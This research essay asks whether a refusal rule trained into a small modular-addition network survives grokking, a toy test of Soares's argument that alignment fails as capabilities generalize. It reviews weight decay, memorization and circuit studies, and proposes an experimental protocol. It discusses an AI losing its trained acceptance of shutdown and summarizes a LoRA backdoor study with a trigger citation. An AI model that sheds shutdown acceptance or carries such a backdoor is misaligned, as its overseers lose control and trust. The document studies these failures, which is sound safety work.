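Weight decay is the closest thing to a motive in the addition experiment, but it puts at risk any constraint that takes large weights to store, whatever the constraint forbids. Soares's AI, by contrast, would keep its training against wishful thinking and lose its training to accept shutdown, even if the two were equally easy to store.

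The forum post *Goal Alignment Is Robust To the Sharp Left Turn* argues that an AI would protect its goals through the turn, much as people try to protect their values, but that training that only produces good behaviour in familiar situations might not hold. All four constraints are trained behaviours, so on this view their failure would be expected and would reveal nothing about goals. Commenters reply that human values have not been very stable, and one doubts that people from 500 years ago would run the galaxy in a way that people today could accept. The post's author later became less confident in the claim about human values.

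The best reply to the objection is to claim only that the experiment tests whether a new mechanism inherits a trained property from the one it replaces. That question makes sense for a system without goals, and it fits well with Shah and colleagues' definition, which requires no internal goal. If compliance collapsed in an addition network, that would show that this kind of failure doesn't require a motive. If compliance survived, Soares could still argue that the network had no reason to drop the constraint.

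On this narrower reading, the four kinds differ in usefulness. A circuit that adds cannot reproduce a random list, so if exceptions survive, the network has kept some of its old storage. An input rule can also persist in a separate part of the network unrelated to addition. The result rule is a better test of inheritance, because the network can follow it on unseen pairs (mirror images aside) only by using the sum the new circuit computes. The preference is a similar test if it depends on the inputs, since the network then has to apply it to roots it could not find before.

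## Whether weight decay erases a constraint during the transition

Weight decay shrinks every parameter at every step, including those that store a constraint. Only gradients from training examples can rebuild them, so whether the constraint survives largely depends on whether its examples are still in the training set. Soares's scenario could fit either case, since a developer might finish alignment training and then train only for capability, or continue both to the end.

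### When the examples leave

Suppose the researcher trains the constraint in and then removes its examples. Varma and colleagues used a learning rate of 0.001 and a weight decay of 1, which multiplies each parameter by 0.999 per step. The addition network that Nanda and colleagues analysed took 8,000 epochs to form its rotation circuit. Over that many steps, a weight that receives no gradient shrinks to

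0.999^8000 ≈ 0.0003

of its starting value. A stored refusal that passes through two layers of such weights fades faster, because its logit depends on their product. It loses 90% of its strength in about 1,150 steps, and after 8,000 steps about a ten-millionth remains.

This calculation is idealized. Few weights in a real network serve only the constraint, and shared weights still receive gradients from the remaining examples. Those gradients may preserve part of the constraint by accident, or remove it sooner than weight decay alone would. Cross-entropy training lowers the logit of every wrong answer on every training pair, so once "refuse" is never the right answer, every remaining pair lowers its logit.

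For the input rule, which requires a refusal whenever a is between 100 and 112, the idealization can be nearly exact. Liu and Lu's two-layer networks have a separate set of input weights for each value of a. If no training pair starts with 105, the weights for 105 receive no gradient and only decay. The network would then stop refusing for 105, but it would not add correctly either, because its answer would depend almost entirely on b. It would therefore be a poor model of a capability that outlasts a constraint. A transformer whose two positions share an embedding table might still add correctly.

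The researcher also has to keep the removed pairs out of the training data. Putting them back with their true sums would train the network to break the constraint, so a collapse in compliance would be unsurprising.

### What it costs to keep an exception

If the refusal examples stay in the training data, they counteract weight decay's pressure to erase the constraint. Varma and colleagues' theorem, in which strength can shift from the memorizing circuit to the generalizing one without raising the training loss, assumes that both circuits give the same logits on every training pair. They disagree on the exceptions, where the generalizing circuit uses rotations to compute the sum but the required answer is "refuse". Weakening the memorizing circuit therefore raises the training loss.

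Suppose the training set has D examples, of which k are exceptions, and that storing an exception lowers the loss on it by ℓ. Training loss is an average, so storing all of them saves kℓ/D. If storage adds S to the squared parameter norm, the weight decay penalty rises by (α/2)S. Keeping the exceptions pays when

kℓ/D > (α/2) · S

If the general circuit gives the sum a logit 10 higher than "refuse", the loss on an exception is about 10. Storing the refusal brings that loss close to zero, so ℓ is about 10. There are 441 exceptions among the 3,830 training pairs, so storing them all lowers the average training loss by 441 × 10 / 3,830, or about 1.15. If α is 0.005, as in Varma and colleagues' simulation with two lookup tables, this reduction outweighs the weight decay penalty for adding up to about 460 to the squared norm.

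The input rule also has 441 training examples, so it has the same budget. But its examples share most of their cost, while unrelated exceptions have to be paid for one by one. If each adds s to the squared norm, then S = ks, and k cancels:

s < 2ℓ / (αD)

In this example, the limit is about 1.04 per exception, however many there are.

More data widens the difference. Doubling the training set without adding exceptions halves the limit to 0.52. The input rule covers a fixed share of all pairs, so its examples also double and its budget stays at 460. If the researcher capped the rule at 441 examples, its budget would halve too. A fixed set of alignment examples therefore supports even a simple rule less as the rest of the training data grows.

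These thresholds are only illustrative, because AdamW applies weight decay separately from its rescaled gradient and so doesn't minimize exactly this sum. In AdamW, each rescaled gradient step changes a weight w by at most about the learning rate η, and decay removes ηλw, so by a rough calculation the weight stops growing at around 1/λ however strongly the examples support it. This limit depends only on the weight decay λ, although the learning rate also affects how fast unsupported weights vanish, which is set by the product ηλ.

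### Training with 35% random answers

Experiments by Doshi and colleagues show this trade-off in practice, though they were not designed to study constraints. The team trained a two-layer, fully connected network on half of the addition table modulo 97. The network had 500 hidden neurons, each of which squares its input. They gave 35% of the roughly 4,700 training pairs random answers, then trained for 2,000 steps using AdamW with a learning rate of 0.01 and a squared-error loss.

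| Weight decay | Accuracy on unseen pairs | Random training answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Near 100% | Kept |
| 5 | Near 100% | Partly kept |
| 15 | Near 100% | Lost |
| 20 | Reaches 100%, then falls to chance | Lost |

At a weight decay of 15, training accuracy settled at about 65%. On the pairs with random answers, the network gave the true sums instead. Weight decay can therefore remove exceptions even while the training set still contains examples of them.

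With regularization, the network first grokked, with high accuracy on both training and test data. Later, its training accuracy suddenly dropped from 100% to 65%. The exceptions disappeared after the transition, so a researcher who ran the proposed experiment and stopped as soon as test accuracy reached 100% could wrongly conclude that the network had retained them.

The weight norm needed to store each answer may explain why the exceptions are lost last. During memorization, an exception takes about as much weight norm as any other answer. Once the rotation circuit handles the ordinary pairs, the memorizing circuit is needed only for the exceptions. They also take more weight norm than before, because their logits have to exceed those of the true sums.

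The decay in these runs was very strong. With a learning rate of 0.01, a weight decay of 15 removes 15% of each parameter per step, so an unsupported weight halves in four or five steps. At Varma and colleagues' settings, halving takes about 700 steps.

The loss function matters too. Under squared error, the loss from getting an exception wrong is limited, but under cross-entropy it keeps growing as the network assigns more probability to the true sum. This may be why Doshi and colleagues needed much more regularization with cross-entropy to get similar results. With cross-entropy, there was only a narrow range of weight decay in which their network did not fit the random answers, and above that range it did badly on both training and test pairs. The proposed experiment uses cross-entropy, so it may take some searching to find a setting that removes exceptions without ruining addition.

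The collapse at a weight decay of 20 has a different cause. The network generalized, but its weights then shrank towards zero and it lost the ability to add. Compliance would also fall in such a run, and only the test accuracy would show that the network had lost more than the constraint. The team saw this collapse with neurons that square their input and with adaptive optimizers such as AdamW. It did not occur with cross-entropy loss.

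As in two-layer networks, stronger weight decay favoured the rule over the random answers in one-layer transformers and three-layer networks. Both lost all of the random answers only when they had weight decay.

### Suppressed or erased

A network that stops obeying an exception may have lost it, or may still store it while another circuit produces a stronger output. Doshi and colleagues could tell these apart by deleting neurons. They scored each neuron by how far a few frequencies dominate its weights, using a quantity called the inverse participation ratio:

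IPR = (sum of |x_f|⁴) / (sum of |x_f|²)²

Here x_f is the strength of frequency f in the weights. A neuron with weights spread evenly over all 97 frequencies scores 1/97, while neurons that carry out the rotation method score much higher.

Without weight decay, deleting the low-scoring neurons removed only the random answers. At a weight decay of 5, deleting the high-scoring neurons raised accuracy on the random answers, so the network still stored some of those answers, but the rotation neurons had been overriding them. At a weight decay of 15, the same deletion recovered almost none of them because few memorizing neurons were left.

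The logits show the same progression. On a pair with a random answer, the network produced one peak at that answer and another at the true sum. The random answer's peak was higher with no weight decay, about equal to the other at a weight decay of 5, and far lower at 15. Compliance depends only on which peak is higher, so it can change abruptly even when the gap between the peaks changes gradually. Tracking the gap between the two logits would show a constraint weakening before compliance falls.

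Batch normalization, another form of regularization, can hide an exception without erasing it. It rescales each neuron's activity by an adjustable factor, so the network could reproduce none of the random answers even though its memorizing neurons remained, scaled down. Dropout, which switches off random neurons during training, reduced the number of memorizing neurons, much as weight decay did. Stored answers are more vulnerable to missing neurons because they lack the backup of the general solution, in which several neurons share each frequency.

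Deleting parts of a transformer separates memorization from generalization less cleanly. Liu and Lu trained one on sums with some wrong answers, then kept only the 20 strongest frequencies in its output weights. Its test accuracy rose from 76.8% to 87.8%, but it still reproduced 36.8% of the wrong training answers. A similar filter in the proposed experiment might therefore only partly show whether the constraint is still stored.

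### Wider networks store exceptions more cheaply

By default, Liu and Lu trained for 200,000 epochs with a learning rate of 0.001 and a weight decay of 0.1. In that time, a weight that received no gradient from the training loss would shrink to about two billionths of its starting value. Sufficiently wide networks still stored all the wrong answers, because these remained in the training set and training on them kept rebuilding the weights. Long decay is therefore not enough to erase a constraint that the data still support.

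With stronger weight decay, networks had to be wider to store every wrong answer, and narrower networks often gave the true answers instead. A wider network seems to need less extra norm to store each exception.

Doshi and colleagues' 500-neuron network similarly lost some random answers when it had plenty of training data, even without weight decay. Comparing weight penalties can't explain this, because the penalty is zero when α is zero. Networks with 5,000 neurons showed no such partial loss, which the team attributes to their greater capacity to memorize.

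Weight decay also often fails to remove wrong answers outside arithmetic. *Improving Generalization by Controlling Label-Noise Information in Neural Network Weights* (2020), which mainly studies image classification, reports that networks tend to memorize wrong labels despite weight decay or dropout, even when 80% of the labels are noisy. If large models can store exceptions this easily, the collapse of exceptions in a narrow addition network could overstate the risk that large models would lose theirs.

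The same paper measures memorization by how much information the weights contain about the training labels, given the inputs. Storing a list of unrelated exceptions takes far more of this information than storing the input rule. The paper's training methods penalize this information directly. Weight decay instead penalizes the size of the weights, so a constraint with a short description may still incur a large penalty.

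### Primacy bias

Early training can also have lasting effects that make a network worse at learning a second task or dataset than one that starts from random parameters. This is called primacy bias. Lyle, Sokar and colleagues (2025) conjecture in *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* that overcoming this bias depends on the same process as grokking, in which a network substantially changes its internal features.

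They focus on the effective learning rate, which for optimizers like AdamW is

effective learning rate = η / (parameter norm)

An update step of a given size changes a network less when its parameters are large, and halving their norm doubles the effective learning rate. Weight decay should therefore weaken primacy bias as well as remove unsupported weights.

To test the connection with grokking, Lyle and colleagues trained transformers on addition modulo 117 with 20% of the addition table. They trained some networks for several hundred thousand steps at a learning rate too low for grokking. Raising the rate to 0.001 did not make these networks grok, but raising it to 0.01 did, so the long period of memorization had not prevented them from grokking later.

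They studied primacy bias itself on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images. They trained networks on 10% or 50% of the images for 70 epochs, then on all of them for another 70. When they raised the learning rate again at the switch and kept the parameter norm from growing, these networks became as accurate as those trained on all the images from the start, so the damage from early training was reversible in this setting.

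It is less clear whether primacy bias would protect a constraint. The bias arises only when the training data changes, and it did not change in the addition runs. In the proposed experiment, the data would change if the researcher removed the constraint's examples or trained the constraint before the sums. But primacy bias only means that a network learns the new task badly, and it can still forget the old one, so early training on refusals might delay the general solution without preserving the refusals.

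### Predictions for the four constraints

These forces suggest that a constraint's survival depends on whether the data still support it and how compressible it is. A constraint is compressible if the network can follow it with little extra parameter norm, given what it already computes. The table assumes a transformer with shared embeddings and enough data to grok.

| Constraint | If its examples stay | If its examples leave |
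|---|---|---|
| Exceptions | Lost after the transition under strong decay; a wide network may keep them | Lost as the general circuit forms |
| Input rule | Kept | Lost, probably in favour of the true sums |
| Result rule | Kept, and more general after the transition | Lost, perhaps along with the ability to give results from 100 to 112 |
| Input-dependent preference | Kept on the pairs where the researcher enforces it | Drifts towards an even split between the roots |

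The result rule should require smaller weights at the transition. Once the network computes the sum, it can link the results from 100 to 112 to "refuse" and drop the refusals it had stored one by one, so the new capability would help the constraint. Removing the refusal examples from the training data, however, leaves no training pair with an answer from 100 to 112, so training lowers the probability of those numbers as well as that of "refuse".

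The preference behaves differently because nothing opposes it. Once the pairs that enforce it are gone, either square root fits the remaining pairs. The rotation method gives both roots the same score, so even a tiny remainder of the preference could break the tie. In the idealized calculation, 0.0003 of the original strength would still give full compliance, whereas a refusal that weak would be outweighed by the logit of the sum. In a real network, small irregularities would probably be larger than this remainder, and compliance would fall towards half.

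This is relevant to Soares's view that capability doesn't determine an AI's goal. If that view is right, becoming more capable doesn't by itself push the goal in a new direction. But if the data doesn't keep supporting the goal, small accidents could determine what it becomes.

A backdoor experiment on a language model counts against the idea that training favours compressible constraints. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that a specific trigger sets off. In *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026), the trigger was a citation of one section of one internet standard, and the required output was "BENIGN". The researchers stored the backdoor in a small set of added weights. They expected these weights to encode a general pattern, such as any technical authority followed by a section number, because that seemed more compact than one exact sequence of eight tokens.

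The researchers tested 42 prefixes, including citations of other standards and small changes to the original trigger, and found that the backdoor had generalized more narrowly than they expected. The experiment did not involve grokking, so it does not directly test what prolonged weight decay would do, but it shows that a model may not learn the pattern that seems simple to a researcher.

### Does alignment have a simple core?

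Soares's account of the attractor well implies that capability has a simple core and alignment does not. If so, alignment resembles the list of exceptions. The network needs additional weight norm for each required behaviour, and the limit per behaviour falls as other training data accumulate. If alignment instead has a compact description that a capable AI can use, it is closer to the result rule, which needs less additional weight norm once the network can add.

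An addition network can test whether more compressible constraints are more likely to survive the transition, which Soares's argument depends on. It can't show which kind of constraint alignment resembles, because the researcher chooses how compressible each one is. If exceptions survived the transition as well as the input rule did, the lack of a simple core would be a weaker reason to expect alignment to fail. If the input rule also collapsed while its examples were still in training, a simple core would offer less protection than the weight-decay comparison suggests.

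The result rule also suggests an objection to Soares. A constraint that requires a large addition to a weak system may require only a small one to a strong system, because the strong system already computes what the constraint refers to. An AI that understands people well might need only a small addition to act on what they want. Soares could reply that understanding what people want doesn't make an AI pursue it. In the addition network, the sum becomes available at the transition, but training still has to connect it to "refuse", and other rules may fit the same examples with an equally small addition.

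## Which general solution the network learns when several fit

The efficiency theory compares memorization with one general solution, but several general solutions can fit the same training set. Two algorithms may give the same answer to every pair, so test accuracy can't distinguish them. Two rules may also agree on every training pair but differ on others, so the network's behaviour on new inputs depends on which rule it learns. Soares's argument is about rules that give different answers outside training, but the most detailed experiments are on algorithms with identical outputs.

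### The clock and the pizza

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, call the rotation method the "clock" and describe a second method, the "pizza". Both place the numbers on a circle, but instead of multiplying sines and cosines to add the angles, a pizza network takes the midpoint between the two numbers, which lies inside the circle. All pairs with the same sum have their midpoints on one line through the centre, so the line identifies the sum:

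midpoint = cos(w(a−b)/2) · (cos(w(a+b)/2), sin(w(a+b)/2))

The factor in front can be negative, which puts the midpoint on the far side of the centre. The network deals with this by computing absolute values, which is easier for its layers than multiplication. For candidate answer c, the two methods give these logits:

clock: cos(w(a+b−c))

pizza: |cos(w(a−b)/2)| · cos(w(a+b−c))

The extra factor makes the pizza algorithm unreliable for numbers on opposite sides of the circle. Modulo 113, both 60 + 61 and 2 + 6 give 8. At frequency 14, the algorithm keeps 93% of the signal for 60 + 61 but only 1.4% for 2 + 6, because 2 and 6 are 178 degrees apart. Frequencies 35 and 52 would keep 73% and 88% for 2 + 6, so a network can compensate by using several frequencies.

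Zhong and colleagues used two measures to distinguish the methods in networks trained on addition modulo 59. The first is how much the correct answer's logit varies among input pairs with the same difference a − b, relative to its variation over all pairs. This ratio was 0.17 in their typical pizza network and 0.85 in their typical clock network. The second is how similarly the logits respond to small changes in the two inputs. The similarity was 99% for the pizza network, which treats both inputs alike, and 33% for the clock network.

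The method a network learned depended on its architecture. The team blended ordinary attention with uniform attention, which draws equally on both inputs. Networks with mostly ordinary attention learned the clock method, and those with mostly uniform attention learned the pizza method. Wider networks needed more ordinary attention to learn the clock method. Many networks learned neither, since only 34% of the one-layer transformers arranged the numbers in circles. The paper doesn't report the number of runs behind this percentage.

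### Are they really two algorithms?

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations*, argue that the supposed clock networks are pizzas too. In their account, a first-layer neuron receives a wave in a plus a wave in b:

cos(wa + φ) + cos(wb + φ′)

If the phases φ and φ′ are equal in every neuron, the neurons of one frequency together encode only the midpoint of the two angles. Otherwise they encode both angles separately. The team trained 703 networks of each of four designs and recorded which input pair (a, b) activated each neuron most. In the designs with ordinary and with uniform attention, these pairs clustered near a = b, as expected if the phases match. A clock network published by Zhong's team had the same flat, pizza-like disc in its neurons. Only a design that took in the two numbers side by side encoded both angles separately.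 Tests of the overall shape, with 100 seeds per model, gave the same grouping.

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025), from an overlapping team, describes what the two have in common. In addition modulo 59, if a neuron with frequency 15 responds strongly to a number, it also responds strongly to the numbers 4 above and 4 below it, because 59/15 is about 3.9. Its response therefore roughly indicates the number's remainder after division by 4. Neurons at other frequencies give other approximate remainders, and together these determine the answer.

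I think Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues disagree with Zhong and colleagues partly because they looked at different parts of the network. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues' main evidence comes from the input to the hidden neurons, while Zhong and colleagues' measures come from the output, where their two example networks clearly differed.

Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues also trained on 90% of the table and used far weaker weight decay, which made a long delay before generalization unlikely. Their statistics may therefore not carry over to networks that grok.

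The pizza algorithm's weakness could affect compliance with the result rule, which requires the network to refuse whenever the sum is between 100 and 112. If the refusal signal carries the same extra factor, compliance will be weakest for numbers on opposite sides of the circle. Researchers should therefore measure compliance separately for each value of a − b, because this effect of the addition method could otherwise look like partial loss of the constraint.

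### Representations or cosets

Researchers have a similar dispute about how networks compose permutations. Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, trained networks on the 120 permutations of five objects. They concluded that the networks use a generalized form of the rotation method, based on representations. A representation assigns each permutation a matrix so that multiplying the matrices matches composing the permutations. In their account, the network looks up the matrices for a and b, multiplies them, and compares the product with the matrix for each candidate answer.

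Their main network used two representations. One records only whether a permutation consists of an even or odd number of swaps, and the other uses four-by-four matrices. Together they explained 84.8% of the variance in the logits, and removing everything else lowered the test loss by 70%.

Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) recreated the same setup in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* and found a different algorithm. A coset is a set of permutations, such as all those that put object 5 in first place. In their account, a neuron adds one number for the left permutation and one for the right, and the two cancel exactly when the combined permutation belongs to the coset. If the neuron fires, the combined permutation is outside the coset. There are 25 combinations of object and place, and enough such neurons can single out any of the 120 permutations.

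Both teams found that the networks track even and odd swaps, but they disagree about most of the rest. A well-fitting formula doesn't settle such a dispute, because a formula for a different algorithm can also fit fairly well. When Zhong and colleagues reduced a pizza network to a single circle, the pizza formula explained 99% of the variance in its logits, but the clock formula still explained 75%. So if a constraint survives grokking, a researcher would need more than a good fit to show that the general circuit now implements it.

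Chughtai and colleagues also found that which representations a network learns, how many it learns and in what order all vary with the random seed and the training settings. Their training curves for five objects cover 50 seeds, all with the same data-generating task. They conclude that studying one network is not enough to predict the circuits of another.

### How starting weights select the frequencies

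Addition networks also vary in which key frequencies they learn. No single frequency among the 56 candidates modulo 113 is better than another on the full addition table, because multiplying all the numbers by a constant can turn any frequency into any other. Something other than the task must therefore determine which frequencies a network learns.

Ding, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Survival of the Fittest Representation*, found that the frequencies a network ends up using depend largely on its random starting embedding, which already contains every frequency at some strength. They trained 50 networks from each of 10 starting embeddings, varying the other starting weights and the training set. Typically three to five frequencies survived, and the correlation between a frequency's initial strength and its survival rate was 0.85.

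They then altered the embeddings by hand. A frequency boosted well above the rest almost always survived, and one reduced well below the average rarely did. But the starting weights did not fully determine the outcome. When the team left only two frequencies noticeably strong, the stronger always survived, but the network sometimes revived one of the nearly absent frequencies instead of using the weaker of the two.

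He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, explain the selection as a competition inside each neuron. Let α and β be the strengths of a frequency in the neuron's input and output weights, and let D be the misalignment between their phases. Early in training,

rate of change of α ≈ 2p · α · β · cos D

rate of change of β ≈ p · α² · cos D

If two frequencies start equally strong, but one has D = 0° and the other has D = 60°, the misaligned one initially grows half as fast. Growth also depends on current strength, so a small lead widens until one frequency dominates the neuron. The proof assumes very small starting weights, neurons that square their input, and training on the full table. For a grokking run with 75% of the table, He and colleagues describe memorization as a perturbed version of this competition and say that weight decay then prunes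 the losing frequencies.

The dominant frequency can differ from neuron to neuron. In a network with 512 neurons and a modulus of 23, each of the 11 possible frequencies became dominant in at least one neuron. In a network that wide, the random seed determines which neurons learn which frequency, but hardly affects which frequencies the network learns overall.

### A training set that fits four rules

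None of these choices changes the answers of a network that has fully generalized. To study choices that do change the answers, a researcher can remove from the training data every pair on which two rules disagree.

Take the input rule (refuse if a is between 100 and 112) and the result rule. Modulo 113, both require a refusal on 169 pairs, neither does on 10,000, and they disagree on 2,600. The researcher sets those 2,600 aside and trains on 30% of the rest, which gives about 3,050 pairs, including 51 refusals. The training data then fit at least four rules:

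| Rule learned | Only a is 100–112 (1,300 pairs) | Only the sum is 100–112 (1,300 pairs) |
|---|---|---|
| Input rule | Refuse | Add |
| Result rule | Add | Refuse |
| Refuse if either holds | Refuse | Refuse |
| Refuse only if both hold | Add | Add |

The network can follow the input rule before it can add, so it can learn that rule first. Once the input rule fits all 51 refusals, the training loss puts little pressure on the network to replace it. A switch to the result rule at the transition would therefore suggest that the new circuit had made the result rule easier to implement, since both rules fit the training data equally well.

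Refusals in the last column need cautious interpretation because the answers 100 to 112 are never correct in training, so networks might refuse there by default. Even if all of 10 networks learned the same rule, the true share of networks that learn a different rule could still be as high as about 26% at the usual 95% confidence level. If all of 50 networks learned the same rule, that upper limit falls to about 6%.

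The CoinRun agent's training had the same kind of ambiguity, and the agent learned to go right instead of to reach the coin. This suggests a simplicity bias, a tendency to learn the simplest rule that fits. The coin's position was a spurious feature, meaning a cue that predicts success in training but not elsewhere. The remedy was to randomize the coin's position in 2% of levels. The equivalent here would be to put about 61 of the disputed pairs back into training.

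A smaller ambiguity arises in ordinary addition runs. If 20 + 85 is in the training set and 85 + 20 is not, the data don't determine whether order matters. In an informal run that Tom Lieberum posted in the comments on *Hypothesis* (Pope, 2022), test accuracy was almost 50% by the time training accuracy reached 100%. Rohin Shah replied that this is about what a network would score if it had learned only that order doesn't matter. The networks in He et al. also got mirror-image pairs right while memorizing, but their design guaranteed this because it adds the two embeddings first.

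Pope hypothesises that training favours circuits that serve more training examples, because more examples reinforce them and fewer degrade them. He had not tested this when he wrote the post. Even if it is correct, it can't predict which of the four rules the network will learn, since the same 51 refusals reinforce all of them.

### Whether early training can bias the choice

A network could add equally well under any of the four refusal rules, so the choice of rule is a free parameter in Soares's sense. To test whether early training can set it, a researcher could train one group of networks on clear examples of the input rule and another on clear examples of the result rule, then continue training both on the ambiguous set. If both groups end with the same rule, simplicity or the data outweighed the early training, but if each group keeps the rule it learned first, the networks inherited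 that constraint from early training.

Ding and colleagues provide the closest evidence for inheritance. They boosted certain frequencies in the starting weights by hand, and this bias survived into the general solution almost every time. But alignment training would have to create a bias through examples. The frequencies were also nearly evenly matched, so a small bias could decide between them.

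However, an early method need not last. Zhong and colleagues report one network with ordinary attention in which a pizza-like pattern appeared early in training, then gradually disappeared as the network shifted to the clock method.

Circuit efficiency may explain how both results could hold. If one solution needs a clearly smaller weight norm, weight decay should eventually override an early bias, but if the solutions need about the same norm, nothing pushes the network away from where it started. A fairer test of inheritance would therefore use rules that need equal weight norms, such as "refuse if a is between 100 and 112" and "refuse if b is between 100 and 112". The counts are the same as before, and all 113 answers still occur in training. However, the numbers from 100 to 112 would appear only in refusals, so the researcher could score whether the network refuses but not whether it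 adds them correctly.

This complicates Soares's claim that no attractor well pulls an AI toward its developers' goal. If no well pulls it toward some other goal either, early alignment training might determine which goal it adopts, just as boosting a frequency determines which solution the network learns. A boosted frequency carries over because it is part of the final algorithm, so the later system would likewise have to build on the parts that early alignment training shaped. If a coherent agent stores its goals differently from the rules of thumb that preceded it, as the comment under Soares's essay suggests, the early bias may not carry over.

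## The experiment step by step, with controls

A limited search of preprints and the wider web found no experiment that trains a constraint into a network before grokking and tests it afterwards, though one may exist. In the closest published work, Doshi and colleagues mixed random answers into modular addition data throughout training. They scored the corrupted and clean training pairs separately, as any test of a constraint must. But random answers have no held-out counterparts, so those runs can't show whether a rule still applies to new inputs.

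Three other studies resemble this experiment in part. *The Rules-and-Facts Model for Simultaneous Generalization and Memorization in Neural Networks* (2026) also scores a rule and its random exceptions separately, but in a simpler task with only two possible answers. *Grokked Models are Better Unlearners* (2025) studies removing knowledge on purpose, starting from the hypothesis that grokked networks are more modular and so forget selected material more easily. In the ungrokking experiments, Varma and colleagues removed training examples after the transition, but they were testing the general solution and had no extra rule to track.

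The protocol below is therefore a proposal. It takes its network from Nanda and colleagues, its random-answer control from Varma and colleagues, and its neuron deletions from Doshi and colleagues. The branching schedule, the comparison between arms, the measure of stored refusals and the partial relearning test are suggestions that would need testing in a pilot.

### Network, data and constraint

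The network is a one-layer transformer that reads "a b =" and answers after the equals sign. Nanda and colleagues represented each symbol as a vector of 128 numbers and used four attention heads and 512 hidden neurons, with no layer normalization. They trained on the whole training set at every step, using AdamW with a learning rate of 0.001 and a weight decay of 1. The only change in this experiment is one extra output, "refuse".

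The researcher would first use the input rule (refuse whenever a is between 100 and 112) as the constraint, because it can generalize before the transition, which makes it possible to test whether that generalization is lost. The researcher would then repeat the experiment with the result rule.

| Pairs | Correct answer | In training | Held out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covered (a from 100 to 112) | Refuse | 441 | 1,028 |
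| Ordinary (all other a) | a + b modulo 113 | 3,830 | 7,470 |

The researcher adds the 441 refusals to the 3,830 ordinary pairs, so removing the refusals later leaves a training set as large as the one on which Nanda and colleagues' networks grokked. If the 3,830 included the refusals, removing them would leave only 27% of the table, uncomfortably close to the 20% at which those networks failed to grok within 40,000 epochs.

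### One long run per seed, then branches

For each random seed, the researcher first trains a network for a full run of 40,000 epochs, with the refusals in the data throughout. Every 100 epochs, the training program saves the parameters and the optimizer's running averages. This run shows when the network memorized its training data and when its test accuracy jumped.

The researcher can then return to any checkpoint, change the training data and continue training. Every step uses the whole training set, so no examples are picked at random, and two branches from the same checkpoint differ only in their data, apart from rounding errors.

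Branching also solves a timing problem. If the researcher removes the refusal examples right after memorization, the earlier calculation for weights that receive no gradient implies that the model's refusals could be gone thousands of epochs before the jump, so the jump couldn't have caused their loss. A second branch should remove the examples about 500 epochs before the jump. By the same calculation, the refusals would still have 37% of their strength when the jump starts. Removing data may shift the jump slightly, so the researcher has to measure its timing again in each branch.

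Dating the transition requires a rule fixed in advance. *Mapping the Emergence of Regularization-Driven Dynamics in Grokking* (2026) counts an accuracy level as reached only if the next three evaluations are also at or above it. For a clean transition, it requires at least 5,000 steps between 99% training accuracy and 60% test accuracy, fewer than 1,000 steps between 55% and 75% test accuracy, and a final test accuracy of at least 95%. Of 1,000 runs, 177 met the final accuracy condition and 105 met all three.

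Nanda and colleagues' setup groks more reliably, but the researcher may still need to discard some runs. That decision should depend only on accuracy for ordinary pairs, because discarding runs based on compliance would bias the result. The researcher also chooses the thresholds, as *From Approximation to Emergence* emphasizes, so the conclusion should hold for several of them.

### The five arms

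| Arm | Ordinary pairs | Refusals | Explanation it tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removed | 3,830 with true sums | Leave after memorization, or 500 epochs before the jump | The main case |
| Kept | 3,830 with true sums | Stay to the end | A change in the training data |
| After grokking | 3,830 with true sums | Enter after the jump, then leave | Forgetting without a jump |
| No transition | 3,830 with random answers | Leave at the same epochs as in the removed arm | Longer training under weight decay |
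| No delay | 7,910 with true sums | Leave once learned | The long memorization phase |

Most of these controls address one rival explanation. Compliance might fall at the jump only because the network has trained for thousands more steps under weight decay, with nothing to restore the refusals. Ordinary forgetting is a related possibility, since the sums are in effect a new task once the refusal examples are gone from the training data. *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) describes how training on a new task pushes parameters away from the values that suited an earlier one.

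The kept arm rules out forgetting of this kind because its training data never change. If compliance falls there, the network has dropped a rule that its data still support. The earlier comparison of weight norms predicts that the network won't drop the input rule.

In the post-grokking arm, the network first learns only the sums. The researcher then adds the refusals for as many epochs as the late-removal branch had them, removes them and continues training. Because this network has already grokked, it makes no jump while losing the constraint. If its compliance falls as fast as in the removed arm, the jump is not necessary for the loss. A slower fall would suggest, but not prove, that the jump matters, because a grokked network also has smaller weights and may store a new rule differently.

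The arm with no transition fills that gap, since its network keeps memorizing throughout. Switching off weight decay would prevent grokking but also remove the main suspected cause. Using less data keeps weight decay, but the network might have grokked later. *Predicting Grokking Long Before it Happens* (2023) addresses this by fitting a curve for the expected time to generalize at each data fraction and stopping 1,000 steps after that time. Random answers avoid the problem because the network has no rule to discover, however long it trains. They also take more weight norm to memorize than true sums do, so a smaller set of runs with 20% of the table and true answers would be a useful check.

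The arm with no delay can train on the 7,910 ordinary pairs, which make up 62% of the table, because Nanda and colleagues found that networks trained on 60% or more of it generalized immediately. Adding these pairs would cut the refusals' share of the training loss roughly in half, so each refusal should be weighted by 2.07 to compensate.

This can be done without extra data. In *Let Me Grok for You*, Xu, Ni and colleagues (2025) first trained a weaker model and copied its input embedding into the larger one, which eliminated the delay in both fully connected networks and transformers. In this experiment, the weaker model would need to train on the refusals too, or the copied embedding would favour addition from the start. The Jacobian penalty of Walker and colleagues is less suitable because it adds a new training pressure that might affect the constraint directly, although it cut the number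 of steps to 85% test accuracy on handwritten digits by a factor of 7.56.

The last three arms also need versions that keep the refusals in the data, to compare with the kept arm. Including the removed and kept arms, there are eight conditions, plus the second removal date.

The timing of the jump provides another test. Adding some ordinary pairs, but too few to eliminate the delay, makes the jump come earlier without changing the rate of weight decay. If the jump causes the loss of compliance, the loss should also come earlier, but if weight decay alone causes it, the loss should come about the same number of epochs after removal regardless of when the jump happens. Natural variation in the jump's timing between seeds allows the same comparison.

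Training with dropout instead of weight decay would help test whether weight decay makes a constraint fail. Nanda and colleagues made this substitution, and all three of their networks grokked at dropout rates of 0.2 and 0.5. If a constraint also failed in such a run, weight decay could not be the cause. But Doshi and colleagues found that dropout also works against stored answers, so the failure would not show that the jump was the cause.

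### What to measure

At each checkpoint, the researcher records five scores:

- Task accuracy: how often the network gives the right sum on held-out ordinary pairs.
- Trained compliance: how often it refuses on the 441 covered pairs from training, including after their removal.
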